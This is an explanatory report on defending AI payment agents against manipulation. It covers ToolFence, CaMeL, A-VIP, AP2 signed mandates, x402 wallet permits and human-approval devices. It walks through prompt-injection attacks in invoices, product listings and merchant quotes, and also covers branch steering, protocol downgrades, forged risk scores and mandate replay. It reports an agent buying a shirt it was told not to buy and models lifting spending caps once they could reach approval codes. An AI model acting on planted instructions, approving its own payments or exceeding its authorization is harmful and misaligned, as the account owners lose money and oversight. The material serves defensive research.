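Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay a stated amount to the recipient named in a particular bill file. The amount is attested, and the recipient is derived from that file. If a malicious message elsewhere tells the agent to use another account, the program blocks the payment, even though the tool and the amount are correct.

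In that example, the user chose to rely on the bill for whom to pay. In the changed-bank-details fraud, the invoice is false, so a rule that accepted the account number from it would let the payment through. The company has to require that the account number come from `get_supplier`, and it should set that rule itself rather than let a model infer it from "pay the cleaning firm's invoice".

If the agent needs a call that the list doesn't cover, another isolated model can approve an addition. This keeps ToolFence usable but also gives attackers a way to get harmful calls added. In the AgentLAB benchmark, attackers spread their text over several records so that the harmful action looked like a necessary step. With Qwen3-max, they succeeded in 29.4 percent of cases against ToolFence, compared with 76.3 percent without a defence. Li and colleagues attribute some of these successful attacks to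 the reviewing model approving overly broad permissions.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack and completed 64.3 percent of tasks, two points fewer than the undefended agent, but took about 1.6 times as long. The best evidence for checking argument sources and values comes from a different test, which used Llama 3.3 70B and included attacks through the agent's memory. Removing only the argument checks from ToolFence raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent, while the share of tasks the agent completed under attack barely changed.

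### Comparing the cart with the listing

A shopping agent has no supplier records to rely on, because the merchant supplies the product, the price and the description. Louck and colleagues designed A-VIP, an addition to AP2, to prevent the corrupted carts and steered choices that their attacks had produced. It protects card lookups and checks that the cart matches what the merchant displayed.

When the merchant shows its products, the agent's software saves each product's identifier, unit price and currency. A-VIP later accepts the signed cart only if all of these conditions hold:

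- Every line matches a saved product at its saved price.
- The quantity is no higher than the user's signed request allows.
- The currency is one that the merchant displayed.
- The total equals the sum of the lines.

It also requires the money to go to the merchant that displayed the product. Tax, shipping and discounts may appear as separate lines if the merchant displayed them or the user's request allows them.

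If a product description leads the agent to add an unseen warranty or raise a price from €40 to €48, the cart no longer matches the saved listing, and A-VIP blocks it. These checks covered all seven kinds of cart corruption in the tests and produced no false positives. They compare only numbers and identifiers, so rewording the attack doesn't help. An additional scanner for suspicious language wrongly rejected 12 percent of legitimate carts in one stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79 percent of their cart-altering instructions past it.

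The cart checks don't show whether the user wanted the product. They blocked none of the carts from 68 successful attacks that used a false claim about stock or a product's successor, because everything in those carts matched the listing. A-VIP therefore has a separate spending rule that finds the cheapest product meeting the user's stated requirements and asks for confirmation if the cart contains a more expensive one. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

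A-VIP also flagged many honest purchases. Louck and colleagues tested it on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for confirmation on all 16 requests that stated no budget and on none of the eight that did.

A-VIP can't safely block these carts because an honest choice and a manipulated one can produce the same cart. Someone who wants the better shoes and someone whose agent accepted a false claim that the cheaper pair was out of stock would both sign for the same product at the same price. Blocking every such cart would have stopped those 16 legitimate purchases. To tell the cases apart, A-VIP would need to verify whether the cheaper pair was out of stock, and the merchant controls that information.

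Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget and argue that this removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage. But their rule lets the agent spend up to the budget, so a shopper with a €60 budget would see no prompt if a false claim led the agent to choose a €55 pair over a €40 one. A-VIP also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the cheapest match, and its flags only help if the shopper reads them.

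### Correct labels on false values

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the cleaning firm's own staff mistype their account number and then confirm it by phone, every label will be correct but the money will still go to the wrong account. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their survey of how researchers trace agents' decisions. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

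ToolFence failed in this way in a test of 512 proposed calls that the researchers had labelled as legitimate or unauthorized. It allowed all 227 legitimate calls and blocked all but five of the 285 unauthorized ones. All five came from a banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". Because the number came from the user, the most trusted source, a rule about sources gave no grounds for rejecting it. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of their approach. Like the cleaning firm's new bank, the landlord's new account needs to be confirmed through a channel the fraudster doesn't control.

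### Influence without copying

Untrusted text can also affect a payment without supplying any of its values. Suppose CaMeL's program pays the cleaning firm if `reader` finds that the work is complete, and otherwise holds the invoice. The firm writes on its invoice that the work is complete. It has then decided whether it gets paid, even though the account number and amount may both satisfy the policy.

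*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it with fake buttons that lead an agent down a harmful path already present in its plan. A defence proposed in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) checks each request against the limits for the chosen branch. This doesn't establish whether the condition for choosing that branch was true, as the paper acknowledges. To check that condition for the cleaning firm, the company would need an independent record of the work, such as confirmation from the office manager.

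The labels themselves can also miss this kind of influence:

```
hold = no
if reader("Does this mention a new bank?", invoice) is yes:
    hold = yes
```

If the answer is no, the program skips the last line, and `hold` keeps the trusted label it started with, even though the invoice determined its value. Garby and colleagues found this gap in CaMeL, which updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. They built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that untrusted inputs can't change trusted results unless the program explicitly permits it or fails to finish. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policy checks.

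Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. An invoice-reading agent that writes "pay this account" to a payment agent creates the same risk.

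Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It stopped the remaining attacks in their benchmark but reduced the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Tasks that need outside instructions

CaMeL can handle "pay every invoice due this week" because the planning model can write a loop without seeing the invoices. "Deal with the cleaning firm's email" is much harder, since the email determines whether the agent should pay a bill, change an appointment or answer a question. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL completed none of the tasks involving GitHub projects, daily errands or shopping, because its planning model couldn't write a complete program for them in advance.

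Users often want an agent to follow outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarize a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarizes both. A company can allow for this by deciding beforehand which sources the agent may follow and how far. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent follow instructions in a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The supplier company could let emails trigger replies and proposals, but never payments.

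FIDES offers a narrower exception. It can restrict the reading model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then accept that answer even though it came from untrusted text. An attacker can't insert an account number or command into such an answer. But Zhou and Zhang point out that a single yes can still authorize something important. For example, a yes to "Has the cleaning firm confirmed its new bank?" could redirect every future payment, so the answer has to come from someone with the authority to give it.

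Exceptions are therefore safer as explicit endorsements than as gaps in the policy. In LLMbda, an endorsement is an instruction in the program that a reviewer can find and check, and raising trust in a value doesn't make secret data public. The company's endorsements should be equally narrow, with the clerk's confirmation covering only one account number for one supplier. If the clerk could mark the whole invoice as trusted, any phone number printed on it would also become trusted.

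## Signed payment authorizations and what they leave open

The labels that FIDES and CaMeL attach to a value work only inside the software that tracks them. A merchant that receives an order from a customer's agent and the company that issued the customer's card can't see them. Both need a record they can check themselves, and a signed mandate provides one. It states what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay, and its digital signature exposes any later change.

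Google built AP2 around such mandates and released version 0.2 in April 2026. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, will continue standardizing the protocol.

### Five roles, two mandates and one hash

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

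- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** supplies a signed checkout, which lists the items and their price.
- The **credentials provider** looks after the user's cards and releases a payment token for a purchase.
- The **merchant payment processor** charges the card.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate, for example in a wallet app.

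One company can fill several of these roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model to communicate. Every role must run its checks in deterministic code, even if a merchant also has an AI agent that talks to customers.

There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the credentials provider and the processor what the agent may pay. Each can be closed, covering one final cart, or open, setting limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet.

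A hash ties the two mandates to the same purchase. In the documentation's example, a merchant signs a checkout for a pair of gold sneakers:

```
checkout = {1 pair of gold sneakers, $199.00, 30-day returns},
           signed by the merchant
h        = hash(checkout)

checkout mandate:  checkout_hash  = h
payment mandate:   transaction_id = h
                   payee  = Demo Merchant
                   amount = $199.00, card ending in 4242
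```

If the merchant raises the price to $209, the hash changes and neither mandate matches the new checkout. For the same reason, a thief who steals the payment mandate can't use it for a different cart.

The credentials provider receives the hash without the cart, so it doesn't learn what the customer bought. It could try to find out by hashing likely carts until one matched. AP2 therefore requires merchants to use a signature method with a random element, which gives the same cart a different hash each time.

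### Approving a cart, or approving limits

If the user is present, the purchase runs as follows.

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent asks the credentials provider which cards the user has, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs.
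5. The credentials provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and passes the token to its processor.
7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and charges the card. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

A user may be asleep when the sneakers they want come back into stock, so the trusted surface signs open mandates beforehand. In the documentation's example, the mandates permit the purchase of one pair of the gold sneakers from Demo Merchant for up to $200 within an hour. They also contain the agent's public key.

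Once the agent has a suitable checkout, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key and presents them with the open ones. The verifiers check the signature on each open mandate, confirm that it names the agent's key, and compare the purchase with its limits. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can later pair it with one that has looser limits. A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase meets the conditions can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final cart.

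### Limits for an agent that may be misled

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 protects against a misled shopping agent mainly through constraints, which are limits set in the open mandates.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints on payments. They cover the amount, the payee, the payment method, the firm that initiates the payment, the date, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, the total budget for repeated payments, and the associated checkout mandate. Two checkout constraints restrict the merchants and the items. The merchant evaluates the checkout constraints, and the credentials provider evaluates the payment constraints before it releases a token.

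Like the limits on a virtual card, these constraints cap the loss that a false claim about stock can cause. According to the security page, the worst case is therefore "strictly bounded", but this is true only if the constraints are correct and the verifiers enforce them.

AP2 defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes a $100 limit as 10,000, meaning cents, and another reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $10,000.

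The payee constraint also gives less protection than it appears to. A payee entry contains an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, but no bank account number, so the constraint would not by itself stop the fraud with the cleaning firm's bank details. This gap matters less for the purchases AP2 now handles, because its first version was designed for cards and similar methods, with instant bank transfers planned for later.

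Constraints also have no effect if nobody fills them in. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present builds both mandates without any constraints, and that the accompanying software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does set a payee list and an amount range. A user who is present approves the exact cart, which makes the omission less serious, but the user's attention is then the only limit on what a misled agent can put in that cart.

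### 48 threats and a test bed

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published an analysis of version 0.2 that lists 48 threats. Thirteen come from untrustworthy software or a false merchant record, and ten from manipulation of a mandate's meaning. Nine involve attributing an action to the wrong party, nine involve reused or inconsistent transaction records, and seven leave gaps in the evidence.

The researchers rated eight threats as high. Three are the tool-name, caller-role and cross-tenant failures of merchants on a shared platform. Another three combine in an attack on someone buying a camera, and the last two involve downgrading the protocol and forging risk data. The researchers demonstrated all eight on the same test bed as the merchant attacks because there was no complete public deployment to use. The demonstrations don't show whether a card network's own fraud checks would catch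 the payments.

### How a $50 request becomes an $80 authorization

A user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50, then leaves. The agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares each draft mandate with the user's request and raises an alarm if they differ. A dishonest merchant gets a larger authorization in five steps.

1. **A weakened rule.** An update to the checking agent's instructions lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify. The merchant doesn't need to cause this change and can exploit one that has already happened.
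2. **A false explanation.** The merchant's catalog terms state that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorization, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. **A misleading quote.** The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent's software copies the range into the open payment mandate and, having no payee to copy, leaves out the payee constraint.
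4. **Approval.** The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface shows a camera expected to cost $50, with the $80 ceiling and the unrestricted payee described as headroom for checkout. The user sees no warning and approves before leaving.
5. **The charge.** The merchant issues a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

Every signature is valid and $80 is within the approved range, so the verifiers have no reason to refuse the purchase. But they would refuse a camera at $45, because the range starts at $50. Only a price of exactly $50 satisfies both the request and the mandate.

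Aviv and colleagues propose a repair for each weakness. The developer treats the checking agent's instructions as part of the released software, records every change to them, and moves the alarm rule into ordinary code. The shopping agent's software accepts quotes only in a fixed format, and can use the merchant's text as information about a price but never as a reason to raise a limit or remove a restriction. The trusted surface shows the exact maximum and states plainly that any payee is allowed. It also rejects a limit higher than the user's own, or a missing payee restriction, unless the user explicitly authorized it.

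The last repair is the most valuable because it works even if the merchant has misled every AI agent in the chain. But the trusted surface needs the user's own limit, which was $50. If it gets that limit only from the shopping agent, a misled agent can report $80. Having the user type the maximum directly into the trusted surface would avoid the problem, though it would give users one more field to fill in.

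The scenario assumes that the user accepts the on-screen explanation. No real customers took part, so nobody knows how many would have noticed the $80.

### A downgrade and a forged risk score

An attacker can downgrade the protocol by intercepting the shopping agent's search for merchants and returning a false merchant record. The record contains a web address that identifies the AP2 version in use, and the attacker's address differs from the real one only by using the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that compares addresses loosely accepts it and connects to a server that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the later protections against reuse. The fix is to require an exact match and abandon the purchase otherwise. Falling back to the old version would complete more sales, but it would also allow the downgrade.

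In the forged risk score attack, a thief with a stolen card number runs their own shopping agent, so the attack requires no manipulated model. AP2 allows a payment mandate to include risk signals, which its schema describes as data from the trusted surface. In the reference implementation, however, the agent can write this field itself, and no verifier checks where the contents came from. The thief enters a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The credentials provider then releases the payment token, and the processor skips the one-time code that would have stopped the thief. Aviv and colleagues propose that verifiers accept risk data only if an authorized source has signed it.

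### Using one mandate twice

Someone can also replay a mandate that was correct when the user approved it, most simply by presenting the same closed mandate a second time. AP2 makes this difficult because a closed mandate is valid for only one checkout, and the merchant must compare the mandate with the latest checkout it issued. The closed mandates in the documentation also name their intended recipient and contain a one-time value. Louck and colleagues describe an additional layer, ZTRV, which uses single-use values to tie mandates to their context and adds about 3.8 milliseconds. Manipulated decisions are outside its scope.

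It is harder to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. Suppose a user approves one pair of shoes for up to $100 from any of five shops, and a misled agent signs a closed mandate for each shop. Each shop verifies an order for one pair within the limit and has no access to the other shops' records. The user could end up with five pairs and a $500 bill.

AP2 prohibits an agent that has presented one closed mandate from signing another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. But the security page assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, which AP2 elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the implementation notes suggest having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

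The credentials provider can more easily catch the repeats, because it receives all five payment mandates if the agent uses the same card. Yet the AP2 security page says only that credentials providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, which leaves the choice to each company. Aviv and colleagues treat rejection as a requirement unless the user has allowed repeated purchases. A provider can meet this requirement by marking an open mandate as used in the same indivisible step that approves the payment, much as `release_payment` reserves money under an invoice number.

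Replay didn't make the list of eight high-rated threats, but that is partly due to the scoring formula. The score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating of how much AI agents contribute to the threat, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. A score of 7.0 counts as high:

| Threat | Conventional severity | Agent factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
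| Manipulated text before signing | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Replay by a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Replay by several agents at once | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

Replay has the higher conventional severity but scores lower because it depends less on how a model behaves. Eight independent experts reproduced the original severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings, which shows that people can apply the formula consistently but not that its two halves deserve equal weight. A company deciding what to fix first should not put off replay because of its medium rating.

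### What a signature in a crypto wallet permits

AP2 also works with x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. A web server answers an agent's request with status code 402 and specifies the blockchain network, asset, recipient address and amount for the payment. The agent's wallet signs a payment. A facilitator, a service that acts for the merchant, verifies the payment and submits it to the blockchain.

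The signature in the wallet creates a problem that card payments don't have. The buyer approves a merchant and a sum in dollars, but the wallet signs an object whose effect depends on a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, compare what the buyer approved with what the signed object makes possible. They reduce the mandate *M* to five facts:

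```
M = (chain, asset, payees, cap, [start, end])

allowed(M) = every series of transfers on that chain and in that asset
             in which each transfer goes to a listed payee between
             start and end, and the total is at most the cap

closure(s) = every series of transfers out of the buyer's account that
             a holder of the signed object s could cause without
             another signature from the buyer

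s respects M if   closure(s) ⊆ allowed(M)
```

closure(*s*) is called the authority closure of the object. Its definition allows for anyone except the buyer, the wallet and the known contracts to be dishonest. The agent, the merchant and the facilitator may therefore submit the object at any time, submit it again or split the amount. The object fails if the closure contains even one forbidden series of transfers.

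### The $25 coffee permit

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to pay the coffee seller Bean & Byte at most $25 in the stablecoin USDC, on the network Base, by Friday. The wallet then receives a request to sign a permit, a common type of token authorization. The permit lists Bean & Byte's address, 25 USDC, the correct contract on Base and a deadline of Friday. Everything on the screen matches the buyer's instructions.

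But a permit only gives the named party an allowance, which is a standing right to move up to 25 USDC from the buyer's account to any address. The Friday deadline applies only to submitting the permit to the blockchain. Once the permit is submitted, the allowance lasts until the named party spends it or the buyer cancels it.

Bean & Byte could submit the permit on Thursday and leave the money where it is. A thief who stole the shop's private key a month later could then send the 25 USDC to their own address. This transfer belongs to closure(*s*) but not to allowed(*M*), because it goes to the wrong payee and happens after Friday. In one of the researchers' tests, a permit for 285.09 USDC with a deadline about 31 hours after signing still let an attacker take the money on the 32nd day.

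No choice of amount or deadline makes a permit safe under this definition. You and colleagues prove that an object which can move the buyer's money respects a mandate only if it fixes who gets paid, caps the total and limits when the money can move. Some common wallet objects can do all of this and others can't:

| Signed object | Who chooses the recipient | When the money can move | Can it respect a mandate with an expiry? |
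|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The party holding the allowance | Any time until spent or cancelled | Never |
| ERC-3009 authorization, supported by USDC | The buyer, in the signed text | Between two signed times | Yes |
| Ordinary transfer, signed and left with the agent | The buyer, in the signed text | Any time until used or invalidated | Never |
| Delegation to an agent | Depends on the limits attached | Depends on the limits attached | Yes, with the right limits |

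Delegations need particular care because their limits interact. Fixing the recipient doesn't help if the agent may still grant allowances, since that recipient can then get an allowance and spend it anywhere. A limit of $10 a day can also be misleading, because it permits $70 over a seven-day mandate.

### Checks that miss unsafe signatures

To test existing checks, the researchers generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 types. Some were correct, and others had faults such as a look-alike address, a misplaced decimal or a late deadline. They then ran 62,979 attack programs against contract code on local test blockchains. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer that the mandate forbade.

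| Check | Unsafe objects accepted, of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Displayed payee, amount, asset and chain match the mandate | 570 |
| The same, plus the displayed expiry | 295 |
| Address allowlist, plus amount, asset and chain | 646 |
| Both of the previous two checks | 265 |
| Simulating the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulation, plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 |

The 265 objects that passed both a field-and-expiry check and an address allowlist vary in how dangerous they are. Ninety are permits and similar objects that let somebody else choose the recipient, so a thief could take the full amount. Another 90 only become valid before the mandate begins, and 55 violate a limit by a tiny margin. The remaining 30 are pairs of authorizations that are each within the cap but together make a single payment twice. An agent might create such a pair when it retries after a timeout.

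Simulation fails because it runs only the expected payment. Running the coffee permit moves no money, so the simulator shows no change in the buyer's balance and does not reveal what the shop could do later.

The x402 facilitator's check has a different weakness, because it compares the payment with requirements that the merchant wrote. If a dishonest merchant requests too much money, the payment still passes as long as it matches the request. Of the 780 unsafe objects to which the check applies, it accepted 120 when the researchers derived the requirements from the buyer's mandate and 690 when the merchant could write them.

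You et al. built a checker called Closure. It works out who could receive money from an object, how much and when, and refuses the signature unless all of this lies within the mandate. It also refuses objects that depend on contract code it doesn't recognize. Closure rejected all 1,680 unsafe objects and accepted the 450 others, typically in 12 microseconds or less. The researchers also connected it to x402's reference client for two local purchases of 25 USDC, and both went through. On one of the two routes, the client's own limit was 40 USDC, but Closure refused a request for 26 because the buyer had authorized only 25.

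The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote the checker and most of the attacks. They partly addressed this with a program that composes its own attacks. It broke 49 of the 56 unsafe objects in a sample and none that Closure had accepted. The objects were generated to cover chosen faults, so the table doesn't show how often a real wallet receives an unsafe request, and a different mix of faults would have changed every number in it. The coffee permit's weakness doesn't depend on the mix, because it comes from how permits work.

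Closure also relies on the mandate it receives. The wallet must use trusted registries to translate "Bean & Byte" into a blockchain address and dollars into units of a token. If a fraudster gets a false address into the registry, Closure will approve payments to it, just as the supplier company's payee test accepted a fraudster's number that was already on file. Closure does require a list of payees, so it would not accept the camera buyer's mandate as written. If that mandate had named the merchant, a payment of $80 would have passed.

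### What a mandate proves in a dispute

Debi and colleagues point out that AP2 protects the transaction but not the reasoning that leads to it, because the same model interprets the user's request and drafts the mandate. The camera buyer's signature proves that somebody approved spending up to $80, but no later verifier can tell whether the buyer wanted to spend that much.

Even so, proof of what somebody signed is valuable, because many agent purchases now leave no such record. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access that the user granted weeks earlier. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge.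 All three records can be accurate even if nothing connects the charge to the task.

Under AP2's rules, this order should fail because the merchant must receive a valid checkout mandate before completing a sale, and a user who only wanted to look would not have signed one. The order could go through only if an open mandate from another task covered the shirt.

When a purchase goes through, the mandates and receipts give both sides evidence for a dispute. Whoever examines the dispute recomputes the hash of the checkout, confirms that both mandates contain it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. Because the merchant signed the checkout, a customer charged $209 for $199 sneakers can prove the agreed price, and a merchant that promised 30-day returns can't easily deny it. The merchant also has evidence against a customer who falsely denies placing the order. AP2 presents this as supporting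 evidence for payment networks to use under their own liability rules, and doesn't claim that it settles who pays.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on who signed the mandate. AP2 lets users authorize a mandate with their own digital credential, or lets the agent's provider sign with the provider's key after the user has approved. The second option is simpler for users, but in a dispute it proves only that the provider's software recorded an approval. If a customer denies having approved anything, the evidence against them is the provider's own record.

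The confirmation screen also needs to match the signed mandate. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the confirmation text and the mandate are separate objects in the same request. The shopping agent assembles that request, so a misled agent could put $50 on the screen and $80 in the mandate. The trusted surface can prevent this by generating the screen from the mandate. Aviv and colleagues require the surface to sign only what it has shown.

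Evidence also has to be kept until somebody needs it. AP2 leaves the storage and retrieval of mandates to the companies involved, so a company that deletes old customer data may delete the proof with it. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel's Fortune article, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the records of different companies.

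Even complete records could work against the camera buyer. They would show a valid approval of up to $80 and a charge of exactly $80, but neither mandate would include the merchant's false statement about headroom. Aviv and colleagues recommend that payment protocols tie the relevant catalog text and tool results to the mandate, or refuse purchases that lack them. The buyer could then at least show where the $80 came from. But this material can reveal what the buyer was looking for, so it should stay with the checkout records and not be shared with the card provider.

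## Human approval, revocation and recovery

The camera buyer approved an $80 limit because the screen described it as headroom. An approval protects an account only if the approver sees the payment that will actually happen and the agent cannot give the approval itself.

### A permission the agent must not hold

Many applications ask for approval inside the conversation. The agent writes that it is about to pay the cleaning firm €1,400, the owner types "yes", and the application passes the answer to the payment server. The approval therefore comes from the same software that requested the payment. If the agent can produce that message itself, a misled agent can approve its own payment with another tool call. Separation of duty requires reserving `approve_payment` for the owner, but this only helps if the server can tell the owner's approvals from the agent's.

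*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) sets two requirements for human approval. The server must accept an approval that an honest person gives, and nobody may be able to make it accept one that the person did not give. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the agent controls the person's whole computer, and proves that no system can meet both requirements if the person can reach the server only through that computer. A password doesn't help, because once the person types it, the agent can attach it to a different payment.

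The approver therefore needs a separate device. It has to show the payment on a screen that the agent can't imitate and take input that the agent can't simulate. It also has to prove to the server that its signing key is genuine. Most common methods fail at least one of these tests:

| Approval method | Main weakness | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or email | The code is not tied to a payment the person has seen | No |
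| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | The app never shows the payment | No |
| Security key without a screen | The computer describes the payment, so a genuine press can approve a different one | No |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo | The server can't verify the app's key | No |
| Bank's card reader with a screen and keypad | The owner can hand over the card and PIN | Yes, if the owner keeps them |
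| Countersign, on an Android phone or a Ledger hardware wallet | The phone version needs an intact operating system | Yes |

Countersign is the researchers' prototype. The phone version displays the payment, asks for a fingerprint or face scan, and signs the exact text on the screen. Its code is short, but the researchers did not study whether people read what they approve.

Few companies face an agent that controls the owner's entire computer. A push-approval app on the owner's phone fails the strict test, but it is far safer than an approval button in a browser that the agent operates.

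### A code tied to the payee and the amount

Trusted code should build the approval screen from the saved payment, using the same fields that the releaser will send to the bank. AP2 assigns this job to its trusted surface. If the agent writes the description, the owner may read "cleaning firm, €1,400" while approving a different payment.

The approval should then produce an authorization code that works only for that payee and amount, which EU law calls dynamic linking. If someone changes either afterwards, the code no longer matches. The second Payment Services Directive already requires this for online payments. The agreed text of its planned replacement, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the rule. Regulators may grant exemptions based on the amount, the fraud risk or whether the payer is a consumer, so a company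 can't assume its bank will ask for a code every time.

The replacement is not yet in force. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. At the start of November, the Parliament still had to hold its second reading. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) says most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and those on verifying payees after 27 months. Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian agency report on the Council's vote, gives 18 to 21 months from publication. Either way, the new rules are unlikely to apply before mid-2028.

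Suppose the cleaning firm sends a genuine invoice for €2,600 after a flood. The amount exceeds the €2,000 cap, so `release_payment` would refuse it. The owner could raise the cap for a day, but then every other payment that day could be larger too. A safer design lets the owner approve one exception:

```
approval = signed by the owner's device:
    payment 318, invoice 2304
    payee:     the cleaning firm
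    account:   the number saved with the payment
    amount:    2600.00 EUR
    expires:   15 minutes after signing
    one-time value

in release_payment, if amount > €2,000:
    refuse unless the signer has the approver's role
    refuse unless every field matches the saved payment
    refuse if the approval has expired
    refuse if a payment has already used this approval
    mark it as used in the step that reserves the money
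```

An approved payment must still pass the other tests, including the daily cap. The approval expires quickly because the owner may learn something an hour later that would have changed the decision. It can be used only once, so a retry can't pay the firm twice.

A change to a supplier's bank account needs a different approval screen. After phoning the cleaning firm on its old phone number, the clerk should see the old and new account numbers side by side, the source of the request, and the unpaid invoices that would go to the new account. The clerk's signature should cover both account numbers, so that the approval fails if the record changes in the meantime. The company can also wait a working day and write to the firm at its existing address before using the new account, although honest suppliers will sometimes get their money a day late as a result.

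The bank may provide another check. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the new rules require payment providers to verify that a payee's name matches the account number. This would catch a payment to an account in an unrelated name, but might miss one to an account a fraudster had opened in a similar name.

### Changing a limit is more dangerous than making a payment

If the owner wrongly approves the removal of both caps, the company can lose the whole €80,000, far more than it would lose from a wrongly approved payment of €1,400. Adding payees to the allowlist or creating new roles carries the same kind of risk, because these changes affect every later payment. They need stronger approval than payments do, through a channel that the agent can neither read nor operate. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten models lifted a spending cap at least once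 when they could reach the approval code.

The agreed EU text requires a bank to use strong authentication, which combines at least two independent factors, when a customer raises a spending limit, changes a password or updates contact details online. A higher limit takes effect only after four hours, and the bank must notify the customer when somebody requests the change and again when the delay ends. Customers may shorten the delay or opt out, but that choice also takes effect only after the delay.

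A four-hour delay is too short for a company that closes at night. If someone requests a higher cap at 2 a.m., it takes effect at 6 a.m., before anyone has read the notice. The company could set a delay of a full working day in its own system and send the notice to two people. It should protect their contact details as carefully as it protects the cap.

Designs for crypto wallets follow similar reasoning. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, classifies a budget increase as a critical change and requires a biometric check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting caps, time windows and lists of approved payees as close to the wallet as possible. A limit in the agent's settings file is weaker, because the agent may be able to edit the file.

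Any employee should be able to lower the agent's spending limit or freeze the agent, because the worst result of a mistake is a late payment. Only the owner should be able to restore the limit or unfreeze the agent.

### How many prompts can one person read?

Suppose the cleaning firm sends one invoice of €1,400 a week, and the stationer sends two invoices of about €100 every working day. The web host's single annual bill hardly affects the average. The table compares this company with one that has 300 suppliers in the same proportions:

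| Rule | Prompts per working day, 3 suppliers | Prompts per working day, 300 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 2.2 | 220 |
| Approve payments above €500 | 0.2 | 20 |

The small company can easily review every payment. At the larger one, spending a minute reviewing each payment would take 3 hours and 40 minutes a day, and the approver would probably start approving requests without checking them. If one request in a thousand were false, the approver would see a false one about once a week, among more than a thousand genuine ones.

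The €500 threshold keeps the approval workload manageable, but a fraudster whose account number was already on file could collect 20 payments of €500 in a day, reaching the €10,000 cap without a single prompt. The company can prevent most of this loss by requiring approval for any payment that would take a supplier's unapproved total for the day above €500. It could then lose at most €1,500 a day across its three suppliers without a prompt. The stationer's usual €200 a day would still go through without approval.

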